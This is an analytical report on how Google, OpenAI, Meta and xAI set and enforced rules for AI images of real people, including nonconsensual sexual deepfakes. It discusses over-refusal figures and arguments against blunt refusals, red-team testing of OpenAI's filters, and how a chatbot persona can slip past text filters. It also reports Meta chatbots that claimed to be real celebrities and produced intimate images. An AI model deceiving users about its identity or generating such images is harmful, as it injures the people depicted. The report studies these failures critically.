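The difference between Google's two responses is the best support for a narrower version of the claim. When Gemini drew the wrong people in February 2024, Google disabled images of people for everyone. When journalists showed in December 2025 that it would put real women into bikinis, Google defended its policies, and two months later it launched a faster editor. The 2024 fault appeared in ordinary use and drew sharp criticism from conservatives, who accused Google of bias against white people. Most of the women harmed by the later abuse were not the users writing the prompts. But fear of refusing too much is only one possible reason for the difference. In 2024 Google was pausing part of a three-week-old feature, whereas by December 2025 Nano Banana was a viral success, and disabling edits to pictures of people would have removed much of its appeal.

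## OpenAI's ChatGPT images and Sora: a published decision to refuse less

OpenAI relaxed its rules on images of people five months before Google released Nano Banana, and publicly explained why. On 25 March 2025 it launched an image generator built into GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, and published an addendum to the model's system card. Two days later Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, defended the new rules in a blog post.

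### The old rules and the new ones

OpenAI had designed ChatGPT's previous image model, DALL-E 3, to avoid drawing any public figure. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes several overlapping safeguards. ChatGPT refused some requests and rewrote others, so that "Lebron James as a jockey" became "a professional basketball player as a jockey". A blocklist covered specific names, and a classifier checked the finished pictures for famous faces.

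The blocks that OpenAI dropped in March 2025 were effective, but they also refused a great deal. OpenAI tried 500 prompts that asked for public figures, and none of the pictures showed one. It then tried 500 prompts from early users that had seemed likely to produce a famous face, and about 0.7% did. But the system refused 62.8% of that second set outright, and some of those users may not have asked for anyone by name.

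The table compares the DALL-E 3 rules with those in OpenAI's addendum and Jang's post.

| Subject | DALL-E 3 (October 2023) | GPT-4o image generation (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures | Blocked | Adults allowed unless they opt out; realistic pictures of minors blocked |
| Hateful symbols | Some removed from the training images | Allowed in critical, educational or neutral settings, without clear praise for extremism |
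| Racial features and body size | Some edits refused, such as making a person's eyes "look more Asian" | Allowed |
| Living artists' styles | Refused | Refused |
| Children | No separate rules in the system card | Realistic new pictures allowed; edits to realistic photographs of children refused |
| Erotic images | Filtered in training and checked by a classifier | Still blocked, with extra safeguards against sexual deepfakes |

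OpenAI still banned erotic images. It also refused to imitate living artists, which it called a conservative choice while it learned how creative people used the tool. This was a little odd, because OpenAI protected a living painter's style by default but a living politician's face only on request. The style rule also had a large gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reported that users could still ask for the style of a whole studio.

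### Jang's argument

Jang (2025) wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that after every launch, OpenAI's staff discovered uses that they had never imagined, or that seemed obvious only in hindsight. People who can't foresee a tool's uses are badly placed to decide what others may make with it, and she concluded that AI lab employees "should not be the arbiters" of that.

She then argued that the people setting the rules rarely count the jokes and ideas that broad refusals prevent as losses, because nobody will ever know about them. Staff would ask whether better memes were worth having if people could use the same memes to hurt someone. She thought the question was unfair, because small everyday pleasures should not have to be justified against a hypothetical worst case.

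Finally, OpenAI now had more precise ways to detect harmful requests, so it could target real-world harm and stop refusing whole subjects. Jang's best example was the refusal to make a person in a picture heavier or make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that those features were offensive. She said OpenAI was still working on ways to tell harmful uses of swastikas from educational ones. She expected the rules to change with feedback and did not regard such changes as failures. OpenAI chose stronger protections wherever a decision affected users under 18.

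The argument is convincing about body size and history lessons, where a refusal mostly harms the person refused. It is weaker for pictures of real people, because the person harmed is outside the conversation and the company is as unlikely to hear from them as from the user who never made a meme. Such harm was already known by March 2025, 14 months after the Taylor Swift images. OpenAI employees also remained arbiters under the new policy, because they still had to decide what counted as real-world harm.

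### The opt-out and its critics

Jang did not want OpenAI deciding who was "important enough" to deserve protection, so it created an opt-out list for "anyone who can be depicted by our models." This puts the work on the person depicted, who has to learn that ChatGPT can draw her, find out how to object, and do it before someone makes the picture she is worried about. She then has to do the same with every other company that adopts the rule.

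Early evidence suggested that few people would opt out. About two weeks after the launch, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described a flood of pictures of public figures and remarked that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. Willison, a software developer, had wondered whether there would be a rush to opt out in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement. BGR, a technology news site, objected that the policy itself made deepfakes too easy.

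The addendum offers the opt-out only to public figures. A reader commenting on Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures. A private person usually gets into a picture through an uploaded photograph, so OpenAI could honour her objection only by keeping a record of her face and comparing it with the people in every upload, which would create another privacy problem.

OpenAI also made the change partly to allow satire and political speech, but an opt-out works against that aim because a politician who dislikes satire can join the list. An opt-in rule would be worse for satirists, but OpenAI could have protected them better by treating different kinds of picture differently, for example by allowing recognisable cartoons and refusing photorealistic images.

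Other critics thought OpenAI was still refusing too much. *Fun with GPT-4o image generation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes "a firm stand against the Fun Police". It accepts that pornographic deepfakes hurt people but argues that two years of fairly good deepfake tools had done minimal harm. That claim is hard to reconcile with the school cases and the millions of visits to undressing sites. The point about other tools is stronger, because a determined abuser whom ChatGPT refuses can use one of them instead. But it doesn't apply to someone who already has ChatGPT on his phone and would never look for an undressing site.

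Willison (2025) welcomed the change for a different reason in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a short comment on Jang's post. He wrote that when OpenAI had the only models worth using, it had felt as if San Francisco's values were being pushed on the whole world. The Decoder suspected that Jang's explanation was incomplete, and pointed to permissive competitors such as xAI and to political pressure on AI companies to be "less woke".

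### How OpenAI scored its safeguards

OpenAI's main addition to its existing layers was a "reasoning monitor", a model trained to apply written content policies to a finished picture. OpenAI said in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that it had also used a reasoning model during development to find ambiguities in the policies. Jang's argument depends on this kind of precision, because a model that can apply a written rule with exceptions can in principle allow a swastika in a history lesson and block one on a recruitment poster.

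To test its safeguards, OpenAI hired outside red teamers and let them use any method to get past them. It turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test, ran the safeguards on them again and had another model grade the results. It measured how often the system avoided forbidden output and how often it complied with permitted requests. OpenAI then automatically generated thousands more conversations from its written policies, some with uploaded pictures, and scored them the same way.

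The two methods gave similar results. On the computer-generated conversations, the prompt and output filters prevented forbidden output 96.9% of the time and let through 89.9% of permitted requests. Adding the chatbot's own refusals raised the first figure to 97.5% and lowered the second to 83.0%. OpenAI took the similarity as a sign that its policies worked consistently.

The results by subject give Jang's complaint about blunt refusals some support. They come from the red teamers' prompts:

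| Subject | Safeguards | Avoided forbidden output | Complied with permitted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic | Filters only | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Erotic | Filters and chatbot refusals | 97.9% | 88.4% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful | Filters only | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| Violent, abusive or hateful | Filters and chatbot refusals | 95.2% | 79.5% |

For violent, abusive and hateful images, letting the chatbot refuse improved avoidance by 3.8 percentage points but reduced compliance by 12.2 points. For erotic images, compliance fell much less. A company that wanted to refuse less could therefore have relaxed its limits on violent, abusive and hateful images and kept those on erotic ones, which is roughly what OpenAI did. It said it was being more permissive than with DALL-E about borderline violence and humour, partly to "learn from real-world usage".

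The full system did worse on prompts meant to resemble everyday use than in either hostile test, avoiding forbidden output only 93.2% of the time. OpenAI did not explain why. Realistic prompts may be closer to the line between permitted and forbidden content, where both the safeguards and the grading model are more likely to make mistakes.

### What the rates leave out

OpenAI graded the system against its new rules. A realistic picture of a senator would have counted as a failure under the DALL-E 3 policy but counted as a success under the new one, so a company can improve its score by permitting more. Running DALL-E 3 on the same prompts would have been an obvious check. OpenAI published that comparison for demographic bias, where the new model did better, but not for safety.

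The erotic category also combines very different harms, counting a drawing of an invented couple and a fake nude of a classmate each as one failure. OpenAI said it had heightened safeguards against NCII but gave no separate figure for them. The everyday test used only written prompts, so it could not measure what happens when someone uploads a photograph.

Failure rates per request also don't measure how likely a persistent user is to succeed eventually. At a 2.1% failure rate on erotic prompts, someone would have an even chance of getting at least one forbidden picture after 33 attempts, if each attempt were independent. In practice, an account ban might stop the user sooner, or the user might learn from each refusal and succeed faster. The true failure rate on forbidden requests could also be higher than 2.1%, because the 364 prompts in that test seem to have included permitted ones and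 OpenAI did not publish how many.

OpenAI also acknowledged that users might bully someone with a picture whose meaning "would only be apparent to the intended recipient". No grading model could catch that from the picture alone, so OpenAI relied on people to report it.

### After the launch

The most visible use of the new generator was harmless to the people in the pictures. Users turned photographs into images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and sign-ups surged. The Decoder found that ChatGPT sometimes refused these requests on copyright grounds, although the policy OpenAI was explaining that same week allowed studio styles.

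Early outside tests may also be unreliable. Willison noted that OpenAI was introducing the generator gradually, and that some users were still getting DALL-E 3 pictures with no sign of which model had made them. Until OpenAI added a label soon afterward, someone who saw ChatGPT refuse to draw a politician might have been testing the old rules.

The clearest evidence of sexual misuse came in December 2025, when WIRED journalists got ChatGPT and Gemini to edit pictures of clothed women to show them in bikinis. OpenAI had said in March that it would apply "particularly robust safeguards around nudity" to pictures of real people. A bikini falls just short of nudity, so a system could score well on the March tests and still make these edits.

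OpenAI described its later changes mostly in general terms. It reported that by April 2026 it had retrained its safety model on feedback, expanded its monitoring and added evaluations for risks involving minors. It said it had also started judging pictures more by the harm they could do and less by whether they matched a list of forbidden categories. That could help with bikini edits, but OpenAI did not give them as an example.

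### The image models of 2026

The April card covers ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI said could, without safeguards, make more convincing deepfakes. The model came with a "thinking" mode that can reason and search the web before drawing. OpenAI tested the model with and without thinking mode on the same 3,112 hostile prompts, repeating some in thinking mode to collect enough failures to measure.

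| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that broke the rules before filtering | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that the filters missed | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Forbidden pictures left, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Thinking mode produced forbidden pictures about a third as often as the other mode because OpenAI had trained it to turn a bad request into a harmless picture. The filters then missed about three times the share of the forbidden pictures that remained, probably because the easy cases had already gone. The two modes ended up almost equally safe, so either result alone would mislead a reader.

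OpenAI's September card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports results by subject and compares them with the previous version. On hostile sexual prompts, OpenAI found that the main new model let through forbidden pictures 0.52% of the time, against 2.07% for Images 2.0. OpenAI noted that none of the differences in forbidden pictures shown to users was statistically significant. The percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with a test of only 193 prompts, in which the new model would have failed once and the old one four times.

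The same results show that the product depends heavily on its filters to block sexual images. The main model answered 87.7% of hostile prompts about hate with a safe picture, which left little for the filters to block. It did so for only 10.4% of sexual prompts, and the safeguards blocked nearly all the rest. If OpenAI loosened those filters, or a bug disabled them, the model itself would offer little protection against sexual prompts.

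Even this more detailed card doesn't report results for depictions of real people separately. OpenAI put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "Other", together with religious satire and attempts to bypass the safeguards. The main model failed on 1.64% of the prompts in that category.

### Sora 2: stricter on faces, looser on characters

OpenAI had by then published a more useful figure for a different product, one that measured sexual deepfakes separately. On 30 September 2025 it released Sora 2, a model that makes video with sound, along with an app where users could share the results in a public feed. To test its filters for the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI generated videos from hostile prompts using a version of the model without refusals. The filters blocked 98.4% of sexual videos that used a person's likeness and 96.0% of those that did not.

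Sora's rules on living people were nearly the opposite of those for ChatGPT images. Sora would not make videos of public figures from a written prompt, and users could not upload realistic photographs of people. Real people could appear only if they recorded a "cameo" and chose who could use it, and they could withdraw permission later. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) explained that the rules were stricter than those for images because Sora was more realistic and added motion and audio. Evidently, OpenAI had not decided in March that requiring consent was unworkable, or that employees should never rule out a whole subject.

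OpenAI, however, chose an opt-out system for copyright. Field (2025), in *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama*, wrote that this resulted in days of videos with a Nazi SpongeBob and a criminal Pikachu. The animation news site Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios told their clients to opt out. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025) that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits".

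OpenAI gave way within three days. *OpenAI to boost content owners' control for Sora AI video app* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more detailed control over their characters, including the power to block them, and a share of revenue if they allowed their use. Altman wrote that OpenAI had debated the question at length in advance but could "do more than just theorize" once people were using the app. This followed Jang's view that rules should change with feedback, but the problem could have been foreseen, since Microsoft had blocked terms over Disney-style pictures two years earlier.

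The likeness rules also had a gap, because dead people cannot record a cameo and Sora's block on public figures did not stop users from depicting them. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), a law-journal article, describes user-made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Robin Williams and other dead celebrities. King's daughter Bernice complained that people were using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, Fortune (2025) reported. On 16 October OpenAI paused videos of King. It cited "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but said families should ultimately have control, in a statement quoted in CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025). That suggests OpenAI had allowed such videos deliberately, though its filters may also have missed some that it meant to block.

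Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reported that other estates could now ask for the same treatment. Like the March opt-out, this put the burden on the family. The people who won changes to Sora had lawyers, an estate or a union behind them. NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted videos of figures such as King and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union.

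OpenAI later relaxed the rules for private people as well. *Creating with Sora safely*, published on 23 March 2026, said users could make videos from photographs of family and friends if they declared that everyone shown had consented. These videos faced stricter filters than cameos, and stricter ones still if they showed children. But a cameo had required the person shown to take part, while the new rule relied on the uploader's declaration, which someone making an abusive video has every reason to make falsely.

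There was little time to see how this worked. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 24 March that it was closing Sora to simplify its products. OpenAI was also ending a deal under which Disney had agreed to license its characters and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said developers' access would end on 24 September.

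OpenAI reportedly closed Sora for commercial reasons. The app was losing about $1 million a day, and its daily users had fallen from a peak of around a million to less than half that, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, also attributed the decision to the computing power Sora used. Civil-society groups complained that closing the app gave no redress to people its videos had already harmed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reports that the company is considering bringing it back.

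## Meta AI: internal rules and chatbots that imitated celebrities

OpenAI explained its image rules in public, but Meta's detailed rules became known only in August 2025, when Reuters reported on a leaked internal document. Later that month, Reuters found chatbots on Meta's platforms that posed as celebrities and made sexual pictures of them. Meta replied that its policies already banned such pictures and that enforcement had failed. This explanation is mostly believable, but Meta had also chosen to allow the chatbots that made the pictures.

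### The leaked content standards

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long. Meta's staff and contractors used it to decide what was acceptable when they built and trained Meta AI, the company's assistant, and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reuters reported that the document listed Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, as its approvers. Global News also published the report, as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic.

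The standards set a minimum, and the outputs they allowed were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". For images, the document worked through examples:

| Request | Acceptable response | Unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift naked, or with enormous breasts | A refusal | The requested picture |
| Taylor Swift topless, covering herself with her hands | Swift holding an enormous fish | The requested picture |
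| Children fighting | A boy punching a girl in the face | A realistic picture of one small girl impaling another |
| A man disembowelling a woman | A man threatening a woman with a chainsaw | The man attacking her with it |
| Someone hurting an old man | Punches and kicks | Death or gore |

The fish is a harmless substitute, like those ChatGPT's thinking mode later produced, though stranger. The user gets a picture of Swift with her chest covered instead of a refusal they could dispute.

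These entries also show that Meta's staff had foreseen the abuse in detail, down to the celebrity and the poses. It is unclear how early they foresaw it, because Reuters did not report when they wrote the entries. They may have written them after the fake nudes of Swift became notorious, a year and a half before August 2025.

The limits on violence were much looser. A request for a naked Swift was refused, while a request for a disembowelling produced the closest picture that left out the injury. Some of this is defensible, since a teacher might want a picture of children fighting for a lesson on bullying. But Meta had spent years writing rules for other people's posts, and it was now deciding what its own product would draw. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, pointed out that producing troubling material is different from letting a user post it.

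Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said Meta was revising the document. He said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. Meta had no comment on the Swift or violence examples and declined to provide the updated document, so outsiders could not tell whether the image rules had changed.

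### Chatbots in the likeness of celebrities

The second Reuters investigation, which KSL published in full as *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission*, found dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and faces of stars including Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Over several weeks of testing, the chatbots often insisted they were the real people and routinely made sexual advances. When reporters asked for intimate pictures, the chatbots of adult celebrities produced photorealistic images of them in bathtubs, or in lingerie with their legs spread.

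Meta had also let users publish chatbots of child celebrities. One imitated Walker Scobell, a 16-year-old film actor. When asked for a picture of him at the beach, it produced a lifelike shirtless image and added a flirtatious comment.

Users had built many of the chatbots with a Meta tool, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift. She had also imitated the racing driver Lewis Hamilton. Stone said she had made her chatbots for product testing, but they were available to the public. Users had interacted with her chatbots, some of which didn't imitate celebrities, more than 10 million times in total. Reuters said her Swift chatbots flirted heavily, but it did not single them out as a source of intimate pictures.

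Stone said Meta's tools should not have made intimate images of the adults or any pictures of the child celebrities. He blamed the lingerie pictures on failures to enforce Meta's policies, which allowed images of public figures but were "intended to prohibit nude, intimate or sexually suggestive imagery". Meta also banned "direct impersonation" but accepted celebrity characters labelled as parody, though Reuters found some without the label. Shortly before Reuters published its story, Meta deleted about a dozen chatbots, both labelled and unlabelled. Stone would not discuss why.

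He did not say which safeguard had failed either. The chatbot format may have weakened the filter on written requests. A user who asks a character called Taylor Swift for a picture of "yourself" doesn't type her name, so a filter that checks only that message would not detect a celebrity. A check on the finished picture could still have caught the lingerie, but only if it recognised the celebrity's face or blocked all lingerie.

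One user had publicly shared images of Hathaway as a lingerie model made with Meta's AI, and her spokesman said she knew that tools from Meta and other companies were producing intimate images of her. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the head of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, worried more about the chatbot characters themselves, because stars already have stalkers and a chatbot that claims to be the star could encourage them.

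### What the court filings add

Some of Meta's safety staff objected to its companion chatbots, the wider product behind these characters, around the time Meta released them in early 2024. The evidence comes from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed in 2023 over alleged harm to children on Meta's platforms. Torrez won the right to include chatbot records at a hearing in November 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). Meta had called the demand "entirely infeasible" so close to trial.

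In January 2026 the court made public a filing that contained internal emails and messages. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters report, carried by DZRH News, quotes some of them. The quoted passages are about conversation and relate to images only indirectly, through the decision to launch a product designed for companionship, including romance.

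In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not believe letting adults create romantic characters under 18 was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, its global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block this. According to a summary of a February meeting, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex". In March, employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls.

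Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". He noted that even those documents showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage ones for romance. Zuckerberg therefore seems to have sided with the safety staff on Sinha's specific objection. The filing contained no messages written by Zuckerberg, so its account of his views comes from other people's summaries.

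Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, had raised a broader doubt in an email. He asked whether Meta really wanted these products to be known for sexual interactions with teenagers, and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". He could be right about the backlash without foreseeing a specific image, such as the picture of Swift in a bathtub, because some users will ask for sexual pictures when a company offers flirtatious characters together with an image tool.

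Meta also received an outside warning in May 2025, three months before the Reuters stories, when 28 state attorneys general questioned the company about sexual role play with its AI characters, some of which imitated celebrities and could exchange images with users. They asked whether Meta had intentionally removed safeguards to allow such role play (Virginia Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Miyares Urges Meta to Protect Children from AI Exploitation Risks*). In the signed letter, which the South Carolina Attorney General's Office (2025) published, they also asked whether under-18s could still use it. They were mainly concerned with explicit conversations, so the letter is better evidence that Meta knew its characters were becoming sexual than that it knew about the pictures.

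### Bad rules and unenforced ones

The remedy depends on whether Meta had a bad rule or failed to enforce a good one. If the written rule permits a harmful picture, a product can pass every test against that rule and still produce the picture. If the rule forbids it, an ordinary test should reveal the failure, and the company has to explain why it did not run one or did not act on the results.

The evidence favours Meta's account of the lingerie pictures. Its staff had ruled out a picture that merely exaggerated Swift's breasts before Reuters reported on the celebrity chatbots, so Stone was not inventing a strict policy after the fact. The published examples don't mention lingerie, but it would be strange for Meta to allow lingerie pictures if it forbade that one.

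This is a weak defence, because the reporters got the pictures by asking for them. A tester at Meta who spent an afternoon asking celebrity chatbots for intimate photographs would very probably have found the same problem. One of the division's own product leaders was also building such chatbots.

Other parts of the record suggest that the rules themselves permitted harm. The clearest example is the passage on romantic conversations with children, which Meta called an error although several departments had approved the document. It could still have been one, since approvers may not have read every example in such a long document. But staff and contractors were supposed to follow these standards when training the product, so an error in them could shape its behaviour even if a stricter policy existed elsewhere.

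Meta also deliberately allowed imitations labeled as parody. Users can see from the label that the chatbot isn't really Swift, but the label doesn't protect her if the chatbot makes a sexual picture of her. Because Meta allowed flirtatious imitations, only its image safeguards could keep an ordinary use of the product from producing a banned picture.

Meta's rules for posts also had a gap. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, overturned the company's decision to leave up AI-made sexualised content of a real person. It recommended that Meta treat AI-generated sexualised impersonation as in itself a sign that the person did not consent. It also called on Meta and other developers to build safeguards into the design of their systems. Meta could therefore have failed to protect a victim of the celebrity chatbots both when someone made the picture, because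 it did not enforce its rule, and when someone posted it, because its rule for posts was inadequate.

### Meta's later changes

Most of the changes that followed protected teenagers. Meta stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with them (The Decoder, *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*, 2025). Meanwhile, 44 attorneys general had warned Meta and eleven other companies about sexual conversations with children (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI*, 2025). In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version. The case later led to a $942 million judgment (New Mexico Legislature, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026), though it covered far more than chatbots. None of these measures dealt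 with sexual pictures of adults.

Some evidence suggests that Meta's safeguards for adults worked by then. In early 2026, Reuters asked Grok and its rivals to sexualise photographs of its own reporters, and Meta's Llama refused every request, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. Many of the prompts stated that the person had not agreed, which makes refusal easier. Nobody had published the same test on Llama a year earlier, so the result can't show whether Meta had improved. It also doesn't show how a celebrity character would have responded to a request for a picture of itself.

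On 7 July 2026 Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator built into Meta AI. Users could tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (Axios, 2026) reported that Meta did not notify the person, who had to find a setting to opt out. Opting out did not remove pictures that people had already made, according to Android Authority.

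This went further than OpenAI's opt-out for public figures, because it covered ordinary adults and supplied their photographs. It was nearly the opposite of Sora's original cameo rule. Meta had also seen OpenAI retreat from Sora's copyright opt-out the previous autumn.

The day after Muse Image launched, the talent agency CAA called for stronger protection of people's likenesses (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). SAG-AFTRA told its members, and everyone else on Instagram, to opt out. On 10 July Meta withdrew the feature and conceded in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark". Stan (2026), in *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*, attributed the backlash to the default setting, which had opted in every public account.

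The feature had worked as designed, so Meta could not blame a failure of enforcement. Critics objected to the design itself and did not need to find a sexual image first. Meta said built-in protections would prevent violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. That may well be right, but *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), Meta's technical post, gives no safety results to support it. The post does report that Muse Image adds an invisible watermark and ranked second for quality on Arena, a public leaderboard, in both generating and editing images.

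Marketing-Interactive reported that SAG-AFTRA called the withdrawal "the responsible thing to do" and that Meta was still expanding Muse Image across its platforms. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey noted in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that the generator accepts photographs as input. Someone who wants an AI image of a stranger can still save a photo from her public account and upload it, which takes perhaps a minute longer than tagging her did. Whether Meta AI then makes a sexual image depends on the same safeguards as before.

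## Grok up to November 2025: permissiveness as a product feature

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023, made loose rules part of the appeal of its chatbot, Grok, whereas Meta blamed its chatbots' sexual pictures on poor enforcement of strict rules. In August 2024 xAI gave Grok an image generator that drew politicians in almost any situation, and a year later it added a video tool with a setting that could undress the people shown. Outside groups warned about these tools months before December 2025, when Grok's photo editing on the social network X caused an international scandal.

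### A borrowed image model

xAI released Grok 2 in mid-August 2024 to paying subscribers of X, which Musk had bought two years earlier. The pictures came from Flux.1, a model made by the German start-up Black Forest Labs. xAI's announcement, quoted in heise online's *xAI releases Grok-2 with controversial image generation*, described the arrangement as an experiment.

Robertson (2024) reported for The Verge that subscribers quickly made pictures of Barack Obama taking cocaine and of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris pointing guns. Unlike OpenAI's pictures, Grok's carried no identifying watermark. Grok also produced images that appeared to show ballot-box stuffing less than three months before the US presidential election, according to Michigan Public's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024).

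In a post quoted in Startup Daily's *Elon Musk's AI generator, Grok, is lacking filters*, Alejandra Caraballo, an instructor at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, wrote that Grok had "absolutely no filters" for images. That was a slight exaggeration, since Fortune (2024) found a few limits. GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?* also mentioned a reported ban on nudity, though xAI had not published detailed rules for images. The ban may not have worked well, given the complaint about nudity on X in Startup Daily's headline.

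When asked why xAI had used Flux without adding filters, Musk replied that xAI's own generator was a few months away and that Flux had seemed "a good intermediate step for people to have some fun", according to TechPlugged's *Musk's New Grok Upgrade Lets X Users Generate Unrestricted AI Images*. Digital Trends reported that one user told his followers Grok was "10x more fun" because it would draw real people when ChatGPT refused. OpenAI dropped its own block on images of adult public figures seven months later.

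Most of the criticism in 2024 was about elections and tasteless jokes. But a generator that draws famous people on request lacks one layer of protection against NCII, so it relies more heavily on its nudity filter. Musk's companies knew about this kind of abuse firsthand, because fake nudes of Taylor Swift had spread on X that January.

### Grok Imagine and the "spicy" setting

In August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, which made pictures from written prompts and turned the pictures into short videos. Users chose between four video settings: custom, normal, fun and spicy. xAI employee Mati Roy had already said in a since-deleted post on X that the tool had "a spicy mode that can do nudity". Roy also said it could make photorealistic videos of people, according to PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos*.

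The Verge tested the setting the day after launch and reported the results in *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). The reporter asked for pictures of Swift celebrating at a music festival, and Grok returned more than 30, several of which already showed her in revealing clothes. The reporter opened one of Swift in a skirt and top, selected "spicy" and confirmed a birth year. In the resulting video, a recognisable Swift lookalike tore off her clothes and danced topless. This was the reporter's first attempt, and the prompt had not asked for nudity.

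In some of the other videos, the lookalike only swayed or gestured at her clothes, but in several she took most of them off. The Verge did not publish a failure rate, but a tester at xAI would have needed only a few tries to find the problem.

Grok Imagine had some safeguards. It returned blank squares when the reporter asked directly for nude pictures, and it added only ordinary movement when the reporter applied "spicy" to pictures of children. PetaPixel also relayed a report that the tool had refused to show a pregnant Trump. xAI had therefore considered whom the tool should not depict in certain ways, and it had apparently built a check that made the spicy setting behave differently for children. xAI either chose not to build a similar check for recognisable adults or failed to make one work.

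A filter on written requests could not have prevented the Swift video, because the reporter had typed nothing sexual. That part of the instruction came from a menu setting. Copilot Designer had also added underwear to its output when given an innocent prompt, but Microsoft had not offered a setting for this. To stop the video, xAI would have needed to detect Swift's likeness before applying the setting, or to check the finished video.

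xAI's acceptable-use policy already banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". Like Meta, then, xAI had a written rule that its product did not follow. At Meta, however, the reporters had to ask a celebrity chatbot for intimate pictures, while xAI's users could get a sexual video by choosing a preset.

There is little evidence that xAI properly fixed the fault. SVPA, which campaigns against sexual violence, wrote that xAI said it had strengthened its content filters, but that the spicy setting still worked and still made explicit fakes of celebrities. The Village Voice's *Grok has a new "spicy" NSFW mode* cited a TechCrunch report that Grok restricted some celebrities' likenesses, including Swift's. Either xAI added this restriction after The Verge's test and protected only a few famous people, or the restriction was already in place and failed the first time the reporter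 tried the tool.

### The August 2025 warning

On 14 August fifteen organisations asked state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Grok Imagine. Common Sense Media, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation were among the supporters of the letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025).

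Musk called the tool an early beta "optimized for maximum fun", and eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett* reported that xAI expected a public launch in October. Instead, xAI made it free for all Grok users on 7 August, two days after The Verge published its test. When the groups tried it on 11 August, it still made nude videos from generated pictures, which could look like specific real people.

xAI did not yet offer the spicy setting for photographs that users uploaded. The groups warned that it could remove this limit at any moment, and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". They were right about the kind of abuse, although the flood in December came from photo editing on X and not from this video setting. Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, wrote on the Federation's behalf that the earlier app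 had at least made it harder to use real photos.

Other parts of the letter were weaker. The groups argued that xAI had probably trained its model on many photographs of real people, but this was an inference, because xAI does not disclose its training data. They also alleged that xAI was breaking laws against AI-made NCII, which they said 38 states had passed, but only a court could decide whether xAI had broken them.

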